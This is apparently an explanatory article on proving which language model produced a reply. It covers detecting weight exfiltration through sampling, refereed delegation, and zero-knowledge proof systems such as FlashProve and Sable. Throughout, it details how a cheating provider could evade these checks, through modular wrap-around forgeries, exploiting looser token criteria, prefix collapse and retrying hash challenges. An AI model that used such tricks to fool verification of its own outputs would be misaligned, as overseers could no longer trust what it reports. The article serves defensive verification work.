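The practical detector sorts tokens into three groups. A token is safe if rounding could plausibly explain it. Any other token is suspicious if it is among the model's highest-ranked candidates (the top eight in the main experiment) and dangerous if it is not. The ranking helps because about one in 1,000 correctly sampled tokens gets the worst possible value on the basic score. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detector reduced the data a server could smuggle out to under 0.5%, so a theft that would have taken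 one day would take more than 200 days.

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate of $10^{-2}$ (1%) for this result, but its list of contributions gives $10^{-2}$ percent (0.01%). If the rate applies to each token, an honest 300-token reply would trigger about three false alarms at 1%, and would have a 3% chance of triggering one at 0.01%. A verifier could therefore act on a single flagged token only if the lower rate is correct.

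The 2% figure comes from ordinary prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts that leave more positions open. They also assume that the checking software is trustworthy, that nobody can alter the log of inputs, outputs and seeds, and that the server cannot predict which replies the verifier will check. Random checks work well against systematic fraud. If a provider falsifies 1% of its replies, a verifier who checks 500 at random has a 99.3% chance of including at least one falsified reply, but in a dispute over one particular reply, the verifier has to check that reply.

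A limit on hidden data also does not limit harm, because a provider that wants to change an answer may need only one bit, while a thief needs billions. If the noise for "No" had been 0.30 instead of 1.30, its total would have been 1.40 against 1.39 for "Yes", and the server could have sent either word without raising suspicion. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that servers settle near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, which would remove much of this freedom.

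### Letting a referee check one step

A customer who cannot run the model can pay two providers to run it, then compare the results. If the results differ, a referee can find out which provider is wrong without repeating the whole run. This method is called refereed delegation. Verde, a protocol published in 2025 by the company Gensyn, applies it to machine learning.

1. Each provider commits to the intermediate values of its run, using hashes.
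2. The referee compares the two commitments at the midpoint of the computation. If they agree there, the first disagreement comes later. If they differ, it comes earlier.
3. The referee keeps halving the remaining stretch until it contains a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. The providers now agree on the inputs to this operation but not on its output.
4. The referee repeats that operation and rejects the provider whose output is wrong.

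If a 300-token reply takes 300 passes through 64 layers, with ten operations per layer, the run has 192,000 operations, so the referee needs at most 18 rounds of halving. To settle a dispute over a forged word, the protocol must count the choice of each token as an operation.

The customer gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest. If both providers run the same cheaper model, their results match and the referee does not intervene. The method also requires identical arithmetic, because otherwise two honest providers could get different results because of rounding. Verde's developers therefore wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of floating-point operations across different types of hardware.

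### What customers of closed models lack

All of these checks require someone other than the party being checked to have the weights, and customers of a closed model do not have them. Karvonen and colleagues state that their methods let users check open-weight models and developers check their own servers, but do not let users verify a closed model. A refereed run also needs a second provider, which is hard to find if only one company has the model.

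Even with the weights, a verifier would also need the system prompt, which the provider normally keeps secret. The audit of Llama services showed how much an outdated prompt and template can affect the result. For sampled replies, the verifier also needs the seed and the provider's sampling code. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers accept a seed with each request and agree on a standard sampling procedure, which would usually take only a few dozen lines of code.

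A court could appoint an expert to re-run a closed model on the provider's premises, using the logged input and seed. The expert would depend on the provider for the weights and the log. A commitment to the weights, published before the dispute, would prevent the provider from substituting another model, and a record signed when the provider sent the reply would prevent it from changing the prompt or the seed afterwards.

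## How a cryptographic proof of a run is built

A cryptographic proof is a file that lets a verifier without the weights use an ordinary processor to check a run, given only public information such as the prompt, the reply and the weight commitment. Producing the proof takes the provider much more computation than the run did. Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation often takes far less work than doing it, provided the verifier can use random numbers that the provider could not predict.

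### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of matrix products, usually a matrix of inputs times a matrix of weights. Suppose the prover claims that $AB = C$. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the verifier can pick a random vector $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

This test, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, multiplies matrices only by vectors. For matrices with 5,120 rows and columns, it takes about 79 million multiplications instead of 134 billion.

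Proof systems calculate modulo a prime number $p$, which means they keep only the remainder after division by $p$. Modulo 7, for example,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=AB=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&6\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the verifier picks $r = (3, 5)$, then $Br = (6, 0)$ and $A(Br) = (6, 4)$. $Cr$ is also $(6, 4)$, so the verifier accepts. If the prover changes the 6 in $C$ to a 5, $Cr$ becomes $(6, 6)$ and the verifier rejects. The altered matrix passes only if the second entry of $r$ is 0, which happens one time in seven.

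The same bound holds for any wrong $C$, because at least one row of $AB - C$ contains a non-zero entry. Whatever the other entries of $r$ are, only one of the $p$ possible values for the entry of $r$ that multiplies this non-zero entry makes the row's product with $r$ zero. With a prime near two billion, a wrong matrix passes about one time in two billion, and repeating the check with a second random vector squares that probability.

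The prover must fix $C$ before learning $r$. A forger who knew that $r$ would be $(3, 5)$ could replace the bottom row of $C$ with $(6, 0)$, which also gives 4, and be certain to pass.

### The sumcheck protocol

In the random-vector test, the verifier still has to read all three matrices, including the weights. The sumcheck protocol, published in 1992, reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about a single value. It works on sums of the form

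$$\sum_{x_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{x_n \in \{0,1\}} g(x_1, \dots, x_n) = c,$$

where $g$ is a polynomial. Take $g(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1x_2 + 2x_1 + x_2 + 4$, modulo 101. Its values at the four combinations of 0 and 1 are 4, 5, 6 and 10, so the prover claims a total of 25.

1. The prover adds up over $x_2$ only and sends the result as a polynomial in the first variable: $s_1(X) = g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 7X + 9$.
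2. The verifier checks that $s_1(0) + s_1(1) = 9 + 16 = 25$. It then picks a random number, say 10, and computes $s_1(10) = 79$. The prover now has to show that $g(10,0) + g(10,1) = 79$.
3. The prover sends $s_2(X) = g(10,X) = 31X + 24$.
4. The verifier checks that $s_2(0) + s_2(1) = 24 + 55 = 79$ and picks another random number, say 5. It computes $s_2(5) = 179$, which is 78 modulo 101.
5. The verifier evaluates $g(10,5)$, also gets 78, and accepts.

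A prover who claims a total of 26 has to send a different first polynomial, such as $8X + 9$, because the true one adds up to 25. The two lines meet only at $X = 0$. At 10, the false one gives 89 instead of 79, so the prover has to defend 89 as the total in the next round. The polynomial $41X + 24$ adds up to 89, but at 5 it equals 27, while $g(10,5)$ is 78. The prover gets away with a false total only if the verifier happens to pick a number at which the false and true polynomials agree.

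Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so if the verifier draws its numbers from a set $\mathbb{F}$, a false claim passes all $n$ rounds with probability at most $nd/|\mathbb{F}|$. In the example, this bound is 2/101. A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. Solberg uses a 31-bit prime for the data but draws the sumcheck challenges from an extended number system with about $2^{124}$ elements, so a false claim passes any one round with probability below $2^{-119}$.

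### From a matrix product to two single values

The prover must first turn each matrix, which is a table of numbers, into a polynomial. For a table with two entries $f(0)$ and $f(1)$, the polynomial is $\tilde f(r) = (1-r)f(0) + r f(1)$. It equals the original entries at $r = 0$ and $r = 1$, and a weighted sum of them everywhere else. The polynomial for a larger table has one variable for each binary digit of an entry's position.

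To check the product modulo 7, the verifier picks one random number for the rows, say 3, and one for the columns, say 2. Mixing the rows of $A$ with the weights $1-3$ and $3$ gives $(0, 1)$. Mixing the columns of $B$ with the weights $1-2$ and $2$ gives $(5, 2)$. Their dot product is $0 \cdot 5 + 1 \cdot 2 = 2$, and mixing both the rows and the columns of $C$ also gives 2. With the altered $C$, the result would be 3.

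The product of the mixed row and the mixed column is a sum, so the prover can use sumcheck on it. Sumcheck takes 13 rounds for the 5,120 entries, which are padded with zeros to 8,192. The verifier is left with one claimed value of the polynomial for $A$ and one for $B$, each at a random point. $B$ contains the weights, so the verifier has to check that claim against the weight commitment. $A$ is the layer's input, which an earlier step of the model produced.

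### Claims that move from the output back to the input

Solberg's prover goes through the model twice. It first runs the model forward and commits to each layer's intermediate values. The protocol chooses the random numbers for the checks only after the prover has committed to everything. The second pass runs backward, starting with claims about the chosen tokens and the logits. Sumchecks turn these into claims about the last layer's input and weights. That input is the output of the layer below, so the prover repeats the process there. After 64 layers, the remaining claims concern the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model looks up for the prompt and reply tokens. The verifier knows those tokens, so this step leaves only a claim about the committed embedding table.

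The backward order comes from a method called GKR, after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. According to *GKR for LLM Inference Proving*, a blog post from the company Inference Labs, a GKR prover commits only to the inputs and outputs and uses sumcheck for everything in between. That works for additions and multiplications. But running a language model also requires exponentials, square roots and rounded quotients, and Solberg's prover has to commit to the results of those steps as well, including every attention probability. Designers have long treated the two kinds of step separately. For example, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposed new methods for both the linear and the non-linear layers.

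### Replacing floating point with whole numbers

Sumcheck proves equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. Floating-point inference is hard to express this way because its results depend on the order of additions. Most proof systems therefore define a whole-number version of the model and prove a run of that version instead.

In Solberg's version, a program rounds the weights to integers between −127 and 127 and gives each column a scale that is a power of two. Each row of inputs is rounded to the same range and has a single scale of its own, so the server can add up the products exactly and apply both scales once at the end. Every later rounding step follows a fixed rule. The server also has to run this version for its customers, because the statement being proved doesn't cover the original floating-point model, which would usually produce a different text.

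Some inputs could push a value outside the range that the whole-number version allows, and an honest prover would then be unable to complete the proof. Solberg looked for such inputs in 3.45 million tokens of real text and 160 adversarial sequences, and found none. Someone who knows the weights might still be able to construct one.

Song objects that a whole-number model isn't the model commercial servers run. Their outputs can diverge in long texts and when tokens are nearly tied, so an honest provider may be unable to prove a reply it has already sent. Song's system keeps the server's ordinary arithmetic and records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. The proof then recalculates randomly chosen blocks from their recorded inputs and checks that the recorded outputs lie within a published rounding tolerance. Because each check starts from the recorded inputs, rounding errors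 do not accumulate across layers.

Sampling reduces the computation needed but limits what it proves. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation is bad, $k$ samples catch it with probability $1 - (1-\sigma)^k$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 105 samples, the chance of missing it is $2^{-105}$, and a provider that makes $2^{64}$ attempts has about a $2^{-41}$ chance of passing at least once. If only 1% is bad, the same 105 samples miss it about 35% of the time. Solberg's proof covers every step, so a single wrong value makes the statement false.

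### Lookup tables for rounding, softmax and normalization

Rounding has no simple formula in modular arithmetic, but a claimed result is easy to check. Suppose the model has to divide 21 by 4 and round to the nearest whole number. The prover commits to the answer $c = 5$ and shows that

$$0 \le 21 + 2 - 4c < 4 .$$

The expression must lie between 0 and 3. It equals 3 for 5, 7 for 4 and −1 for 6, so 5 is the only whole number that works. To prove that a value is in this range, the prover shows that it appears in a table containing only 0, 1, 2 and 3.

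The prover doesn't have to show each lookup separately. Let $a_1, \dots, a_N$ be all the values it has looked up, and let $m(v)$ be the number of times it claims to have used table entry $v$. It then proves the equation

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{Z - a_i} = \sum_{v \in T} \frac{m(v)}{Z - v}$$

at a random point $Z$, where $T$ is the table. For the lookups 1, 3 and 3, both sides are $1/(Z-1) + 2/(Z-3)$. If one of the values were 5, the left side would include $1/(Z-5)$. No set of counts could produce that term from the table, so the two sides would agree at only a few points. The prover has to commit to the counts before it learns $Z$. To avoid adding up billions of fractions, the verifier has the prover combine them in pairs, level by level, with a sumcheck for each level.

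Tables can also hold functions. To look up an exponential, the prover combines the input $x$ and the output $y$ into one number, $x + \beta y$, where $\beta$ is random, and shows that the table contains the pair. Solberg uses a single table of $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) rows, which holds the exponentials for softmax, the inverse square roots for normalization, the reciprocals for division, the curve that each layer's second step applies to its values, and the ranges for rounding.

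Softmax in the attention step combines these pieces. The whole-number rule subtracts each score from the highest score in its row and looks up the exponential of the difference. To prove which score is highest, the prover points to one position in the row and shows that the claimed maximum is the score there. The exponential table has no rows for negative inputs, so if any other score were higher, the difference would be negative and its lookup would fail. The prover then adds up the exponentials, looks up the reciprocal of the total and multiplies each exponential by it.

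### When an equation holds only modulo the prime

Everything so far takes place modulo a prime, where 101 and 0 are the same number if $p = 101$. This breaks the rounding check. A forger can claim that 21 divided by 4 is 31, because

$$21 + 2 - 4 \cdot 31 = -101,$$

which counts as 0 and therefore lies in the permitted range. The answers 56 and 81 pass too. The equation holds modulo 101 but is false for ordinary whole numbers. A forger could use this freedom at any rounding step to change the logits and so the reply.

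A second lookup fixes this by limiting the size of the answer. If $c$ must be below 25, only $c = 5$ passes. For each operation, Solberg proves bounds that keep both sides of every equation below the prime, $2^{31} - 2^{24} + 1 = 2{,}130{,}706{,}433$. An equation then holds modulo the prime exactly when it holds for ordinary whole numbers. The longest sums in the linear layers have at most $2^{15}$ terms of size $127^2$, which keeps them below $2^{29}$. Attention over a long text could exceed the limit, so the whole-number model sums it in blocks of 4,096 positions and rounds each block.

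A missing bound can let a forged value pass the proof. To normalize a row of numbers, the model computes the row's length from the sum of the squares. If the sum is small, the prover first multiplies it by a power of two to bring it into the table's range. Suppose the sum is 130,050. This is too large to need multiplying, but a forger could multiply it by $2^{14}$ anyway. The result is 2,130,739,200, which is 32,767 modulo the prime and so falls within the table's range. The proof would then treat the sum of squares as about 2 instead of 130,050, and the row as about 255 times shorter than it is. A lookup that allows multiplication only for sums below $2^{16}$ prevents this.

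Solberg found another such gap during development, when a random search produced false rows that passed the checks. The test suite now includes forgeries of this kind. In one, a wrong scale in the attention step changed every token that a small test model generated. The verifier rejects this forgery, but would accept it if the programmers had written the same condition in a form with numbers four times as large.

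Lookups can also wrap around. If a forger uses the same forbidden value $a$ exactly $p$ times, the terms add up to $p/(Z-a)$, which is zero modulo $p$, so the equation still holds despite the forgery. A proof for 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B has about $7 \times 10^{11}$ lookups, more than 300 times the prime. Solberg therefore splits them into groups of at most $2^{30}$, each with its own counts.

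A larger prime would avoid most of these problems. Earlier systems, including *zkGPT*, used primes so large that any intermediate value fits without wrapping. But arithmetic on 31-bit numbers is much faster, because each one fits into a single machine word, so designers accept the extra bounds.

### Where the tokens and the stopping rule enter

A proof that covers only the model's layers could also be built for a reply that a person typed, so the proof must also cover the choice of tokens. Solberg's prover runs one teacher-forced pass over the prompt and the reply, then adds a check at every position where the model chose a token.

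For greedy decoding, the prover shows that the chosen token's logit minus each other token's logit is not negative. Solberg stores logits in units of 1/256, so in the bridge example "Yes" has 458, "No" has 282 and "Perhaps" has 0. "Yes" passes because its differences are 176 and 458. A forger who wrote "No" would fail because its difference from "Yes" is −176, and the table has no entries for negative numbers. If two tokens tie, the rule subtracts another 1 when the other token comes earlier in the vocabulary, so only the first of them passes.

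For sampling at a temperature of 1, the exponential table turns the three logits into the whole-number weights 4,096, 2,060 and 685, which total 6,841. The verifier computes the random value itself from the public seed. If the value is 0.72, multiplying it by the total and rounding down gives 4,925. The interval for "No" runs from 4,096 up to but not including 6,156. The prover shows that $4{,}925 - 4{,}096 = 829$ and $6{,}155 - 4{,}925 = 1{,}230$ are both non-negative, which places 4,925 inside the interval. The real random value has 30 bits, so its product with the total can reach $2^{60}$, far above the prime. The prover therefore splits the numbers into ten-bit pieces and uses long multiplication, carrying from one column to the next.

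The verifier has the reply's tokens and the settings, so it can check the stopping rule by reading them, without cryptography. It also checks that the tokens fed back into the model are the ones in the reply.

### Committing to the weights and opening the commitment

The backward pass leaves the verifier with claims such as "the polynomial for this weight matrix has the value $v$ at the random point $r$". That value combines all the weights in the matrix. The prover must show that the value is correct for the weights fixed by the published commitment, without sending them.

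A hash tree lets a prover commit to a long list. The prover hashes pieces of the list, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one or a few remain. To reveal one piece later, the prover sends that piece and the neighboring hash at each level on the way to the top. With a million pieces, this means sending 20 hashes. Any change to the piece would change the result at the top.

Checking a few random weights would almost never reveal that a single one had been changed, so the prover first uses an error-correcting code to turn the weights into a longer list. In the Reed–Solomon code, the $N$ weights become the coefficients of a polynomial, and the prover lists the polynomial's values at $2N$ points. Two different such polynomials agree at fewer than $N$ points, so changing one weight changes more than half of the listed values.

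The code also allows the prover to open the commitment at a random point. Suppose the weights are 3 and 5, so the polynomial is $3 + 5X$. Modulo 101, its values at 1, −1, 10 and −10 are 8, 99, 53 and 54. From the values $a$ and $b$ at any pair of points $\omega$ and $-\omega$, the verifier can recover both coefficients:

$$\frac{a+b}{2} = 3, \qquad \frac{a-b}{2\omega} = 5 .$$

Mixing them at the random point $r = 10$ gives $(1-10) \cdot 3 + 10 \cdot 5 = 23$. Both pairs give the same result, so the four values reduce to two copies of 23, which is the value of the weight polynomial at 10. If the prover had changed one of the four values, the two results would differ.

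The list starts with millions of weights, and each such fold halves it. The prover commits to each shorter list until the last one is small enough to send in full, while a sumcheck links the folds to the claimed value. The verifier then checks that the prover folded correctly at randomly chosen positions, of which Solberg uses 153. In the analysis, a false list passes the check at each position with probability about 0.72, and at all of them with probability $2^{-73}$.

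The provider builds the tree for the weights once for each model. The weight commitment $C_W$ is a hash of the tree's top nodes, and every later proof opens the same tree at new random positions. The prover puts the intermediate values of a run into similar trees and combines all the claims with random multipliers, so that one opening at the end checks them all.

### Challenges derived by hashing

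In the protocol described so far, the verifier has to choose a random number after every message. One of Solberg's proofs for 4,096 tokens requires about 510,000 such numbers, which would make a live exchange impractical. A live exchange would also convince only the verifier who took part, since nobody else knows whether the numbers were random.

The Fiat–Shamir method replaces the verifier's choices with a hash function. The prover hashes the statement and everything it has sent so far, and uses the result as the next random number. In the matrix example, the prover hashes $A$, $B$ and $C$ to get $r$. A forger who then changes $C$ to suit $r$ gets a different $r$. The messages together form the proof, and anyone can later recompute the hashes and check it.

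The hash must cover everything the resulting number is used to check. In Solberg's system, it covers the prompt, the reply, the nonce, the settings, the weight commitment and a digest of all other constants, such as the contents of the lookup table. The prover adds its commitments and lookup counts to the hash before it learns $Z$, and adds its folded lists before it learns which positions it must open.

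Forgers can still retry by making a harmless change to a commitment, which gives them new random numbers that might be lucky. Nobody sees the failed attempts, so designers aim for error probabilities far below what a live verifier would need. Solberg also requires the prover to solve a puzzle on each attempt, taking about $2^{30}$ hash calculations, before it learns the positions. This lowers the effective chance of success from $2^{-73}$ to $2^{-103}$ per hash.

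### Masking what the proof reveals

A proof built from these parts would be sound but would leak information. In the two-variable example, the first message, $7X + 9$, reveals that the terms with $x_1 = 0$ add up to 9. In a real proof, such partial sums depend on the weights and on hidden parts of the prompt. Every opening of the hash tree also exposes a few values of the stretched list.

A mask can hide the messages. Before the sumcheck starts, the prover commits to a random polynomial and announces its total, say 64. The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 3, and the two run the protocol on the original polynomial plus three times the mask. If the mask's first message would be $40X + 12$, the prover sends

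$$7X + 9 + 3(40X + 12) = 26X + 45 \pmod{101}.$$

This adds up to $45 + 71 = 15$ modulo 101, as does $25 + 3 \cdot 64$, so the check still works. Someone who doesn't know the mask cannot tell the original message from any other with the same total. The hash trees need similar protection. The prover adds random numbers to each list before stretching it, and a random value to each piece before hashing it, so nobody can test guesses against the hashes. Solberg describes each of these parts as standard but has not yet combined them with the rest of the system.

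A mask may hide the weights for only a limited number of proofs, because each proof opens the same commitment in new places. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Solberg its commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests. This is consistent with the figure of about 16 million requests in Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), if each batch has 24 requests. Song avoids the limit by opening the weight commitment inside the proof, so the verifier never sees the opened values.

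Song also points to a leak that masking cannot stop. When a server's ordinary arithmetic disagrees with the whole-number model, the server can fail to produce a proof. Whether it fails depends on hidden intermediate values, so a customer who sends enough requests can learn something from the failures alone.

### What soundness promises

Solberg states the guarantee as follows. Suppose no weights behind the commitment make the three conditions for a produced reply true. A prover that evaluates the hash function at most $Q$ times can then make the verifier accept with a probability of at most

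$$Q \cdot 2^{-103.4} + O\!\left(\frac{Q^2}{2^{256}}\right).$$

The second term covers the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash, and is negligible. Even with an enormous effort of $Q = 2^{64}$, the forger succeeds about once in 700 billion tries. The bound applies to each false statement, even one that changes a single token of the reply.

This figure depends on several assumptions. One is that the hash function's outputs are truly random, which is not exactly true of any real function. Cryptographers make the same assumption for other proof systems already in use. Razzaq reports that, according to Anthropic, FlashProve's reliance on hash functions also protects it against quantum computers. Some older systems rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve.

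The verifier must also get the weight commitment and the digest of the constants from a source other than the server. A server that supplied its own digest could choose its own exponential table, and so its own model. The theorem also assumes that the committed weights lie between −127 and 127, because the protection against wrap-around depends on that range. Anyone can check this for an open-weight model by recomputing the commitment. A closed model would need a separate proof of the range for each release, and Solberg has not built such a proof.

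One step of the mathematics has less support than the rest. Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers this exact way of folding lists of different lengths, and combines several known results instead. The estimated error for this step is $2^{-163.6}$, so even if the true error were considerably larger, the overall figure would not change.

Finally, the program that the verifier runs has to match the protocol that the theorem describes. Anthropic's team stated and proved FlashProve's soundness, zero-knowledge property and completeness (an honest prover succeeds) in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the release includes two verifiers. One is written in Lean, and the team has proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other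 is written in C++, runs faster and is meant for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system.

No part of FlashProve's prover has been formally verified. This matters more for secrecy than for soundness. A faulty prover could omit a mask and reveal weights in a proof that the verifier accepts, but the verifier should reject false statements no matter what software produced the proof.

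## What current proof systems cover and cost

Published speeds for proof systems are hard to compare because the systems prove different statements. One proof may cover a whole reply, while another covers only a single token. It helps to know what a system's proofs cover before looking at its speed.

The earliest proofs for language models covered only small models or parts of a run. Solberg reports that zkLLM (2024) could prove an inference from models of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. zkGPT (Qu and colleagues, 2025) took about 22 seconds on a conventional processor to prove GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as limited to particular components such as softmax. The system it presents covers every generated token. It proves about 174 tokens per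 minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer open-weight model from Google, and checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute.

### FlashProve

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released it in November 2026, calling it "intermediate progress". They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. Razzaq reports that the prover's work depends on the smaller number. The prover also loads the weights from ordinary memory one layer-sized piece at a time, so it can run on a single H100 GPU with about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

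Each FlashProve proof covers a window of at most 1,024 tokens. In batches of 24 windows, the prover handles about 111 tokens per second, and a batch takes around 221 seconds. Proving a window alone takes about one minute, over six times its share of the GPU time in a batch. Each proof is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. If the hardware was comparable, FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster.

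Pogorelec reports that proving still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model in vLLM on eight H100s, or 94 times at the heaviest load. Song describes this baseline as prefill, a single pass over a given text. Since generation is three to ten times slower, the overhead relative to generating a reply could be only 7 to 31 times. Either way, proving every request would be very expensive, but proving one randomly chosen request in 1,000 would add less than 10% to the GPU bill.

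The 111 tokens per second are tokens that pass through the model, but Solberg notes that by default a proof covers only the greedy token that follows the window, not the tokens inside it. Suppose a forger types "Yes, the inspectors found" as the start of a reply about the bridge, and the model's most probable next token is "no". The proof for "no" is valid, even though the forger wrote everything before it. Constantin writes that each reply comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it, which overstates what the default setting proves.

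A provider could cover a whole greedy reply with a separate default proof for every token. A 300-token reply would need 300 overlapping windows. If each took as much time and storage as a full window, one H100 would need about 45 minutes to prove them all, the proofs would take up 5.6 GB, and a verifier would need 85 minutes to check them.

The optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser criterion than greedy choice. A strict criterion would reject some genuine tokens if an ordinary server had generated the reply, because FlashProve proves a whole-number version of the model. Solberg reports that this version's most probable token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of test texts and 9.4% in another. At those rates, about 20 to 28 tokens in a genuine 300-token greedy reply would fail a strict check.

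A looser criterion also gives a forger more tokens to choose from. The logits of "Yes" and "No" in the bridge example are 0.69 apart, so a rule that accepted any token within 1 of the highest logit would accept either answer. Anyone relying on the optional policy therefore needs to know how loose its criterion is. Neither policy covers seeded sampling or shows that the reply is complete.

### Sable

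Solberg's Sable covers the full statement: every generated token, sampling from a seed that the server did not choose, and the stopping rule. Proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, including the prompt, took 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000. Four such sequences took 253 seconds together, and one sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds. The last two jobs contain the same number of tokens, but the single sequence took longer because its tokens attend to more earlier ones. Attention accounts for about half of the work at that length.

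Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model in Solberg's own serving software. Proving the 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, which is too expensive for every chat message but trivial in a lawsuit. The multiple is lower than FlashProve's, but the two aren't directly comparable because their baselines are different programs running different models. Solberg also compares proving time per active parameter and token. By that measure, FlashProve is about as fast as Sable on models that use all their weights for every token, and 6 to 11 times faster than Sable on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, even though FlashProve also hides the weights. Sable took 84.7 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from that model and 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B, which uses about ten times as many weights per token.

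Sable's proofs are also larger. The proof for the 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B is 134.8 MiB, and sizes across the three models range from 106 to 477 MiB. Checking one takes 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core. Solberg recommends the system only for open-weight models, because the proofs leak weights, and only for verifiers, such as auditors, who can handle files of this size.

A provider can save time by proving several sequences in one batch, but the verifier then has to see all of the prompts and replies in it. Batching requests from different customers would therefore reveal their conversations to one another.

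Solberg plans to address both size and secrecy with a second proof, which would show that a verifier has accepted the first one. The second proof would have to cover about 4.2 million hash calculations for a 4,096-token text. Proving the constraints for these calculations would take about 12 seconds, at the measured 2.8 microseconds each. Solberg has built this component but not the rest of the second proof, and lists a machine-checked security proof like FlashProve's as future work.

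### FlashProve-Next

Song, an independent researcher, designed FlashProve-Next for closed models running on ordinary floating-point software. The provider records the run and later proves randomly chosen pieces of it. An accepted proof means that the share of the computation outside the rounding tolerance is below $\sigma$ and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule is below $\rho$. Both thresholds are 0.5 by default.

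The number of samples follows from a short calculation. As before, $k$ random samples all miss a bad share $s$ with probability $(1-s)^k$. A provider that retries $Q$ times, with new samples each time, passes at least once with a probability of at most $Q(1-s)^k$. To keep this at or below $\varepsilon$,

$$Q(1-s)^k \le \varepsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k \ge \frac{\log_2(Q/\varepsilon)}{-\log_2(1-s)} .$$

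Song's defaults are $Q = 2^{64}$ and $\varepsilon = 2^{-40}$, so the numerator is 104. At a threshold of 0.5, each sample halves the cheater's chances, so 104 samples are enough. Song's own figures are slightly higher and apply to each of three pools, which together cover the computation and the choice of tokens.

| Threshold | Samples by the formula, $\varepsilon = 2^{-40}$ | Samples by the formula, $\varepsilon = 2^{-41}$ | Song's samples per pool | Song's total | Proving cost relative to the default |
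|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 104 | 105 | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 203 | 205 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 324 | 327 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 685 | 691 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The figures match exactly if the formula uses half of the permitted error. Song presumably reserves the rest for other ways the proof could fail.

Song acknowledges that the default thresholds let a provider skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the tokens, on every reply without violating the guarantee. For example, 149 tokens of a 300-token reply could come from another source.

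Sampling makes such extreme cheating harder than it sounds if one failed sample invalidates a proof, as in the formula. A cheater who replaced 49% of the tokens would need about $5 \times 10^{30}$ attempts to pass. Replacing 20% would take only about 15 billion attempts, and 10% about 64,000. If a cheater changes one token in a 300-token reply, such as "No" to "Yes", the 105 samples miss it 70% of the time. When the prover derives the samples by hashing, an attempt can take very little computation, because changing one random value in the hash tree and recomputing a few hashes gives a new set of samples. A provider willing to run one full pass over the altered text could therefore rewrite a tenth of the reply with little further computation.

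The defaults make more sense against providers that cheat to save money. If a provider sends a request to a cheaper model, nearly all of the computation in that reply is bad. In Song's measurements, quantizing every matrix product made 68% of the computation bad, or all of it when connected steps were also counted as bad.

A cheater can still skip some of the work. In what Song calls prefix collapse, the cheater sets the internal values for the beginning of a text to zero above a certain layer. The later layers then do correct arithmetic on zeros, which needs no real computation. For an 80-layer model cut at layer 6, Song estimates that this avoids about 70% of the work of reading the text, although only about 4% of the computation counts as bad. By the formula, such a run would pass about once in 73 attempts. Song excludes the attack from the guarantee because its only purpose would be to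 fool this proof system. Nobody has measured how much it would damage the replies, so a customer who suspects deliberate fraud has less reason to dismiss it.

A provider can also skip attention to earlier tokens that barely affect the result, because the change is no larger than a rounding error. On Qwen3-4B, Song found that this could save 12–15% of the computation with 4,000 tokens of context and 34–55% with 16,000 to 32,000. Recording one more value from the attention step reduces these savings to 6–8% and 19–37%, respectively. All these figures are upper limits that assume a cheating provider knows in advance which tokens to skip.

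The strongest results so far come from very small models. Song's complete proofs with the intended number of samples are for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. One took 450 seconds on a GPU and was 8 MiB. It used a weaker mode with 51 samples per pool and an outside source of randomness, which limits the chance of successful cheating to $2^{-20}$ over $2^{30}$ attempts. Sable proved every step for a model about 50 times larger in a fifth of the time, but it hid nothing and ran on a different GPU.

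Song used a reduced development setting for Qwen3-4B. The 1.49 seconds reported for Qwen3-30B-A3B covers only one of the six kinds of statement that the verifier supports, and that test used public weights. Song expects the work to grow with the sampled parts of the weights rather than the whole model, but these tests do not establish how much work a complete, private proof would take for a large commercial model.

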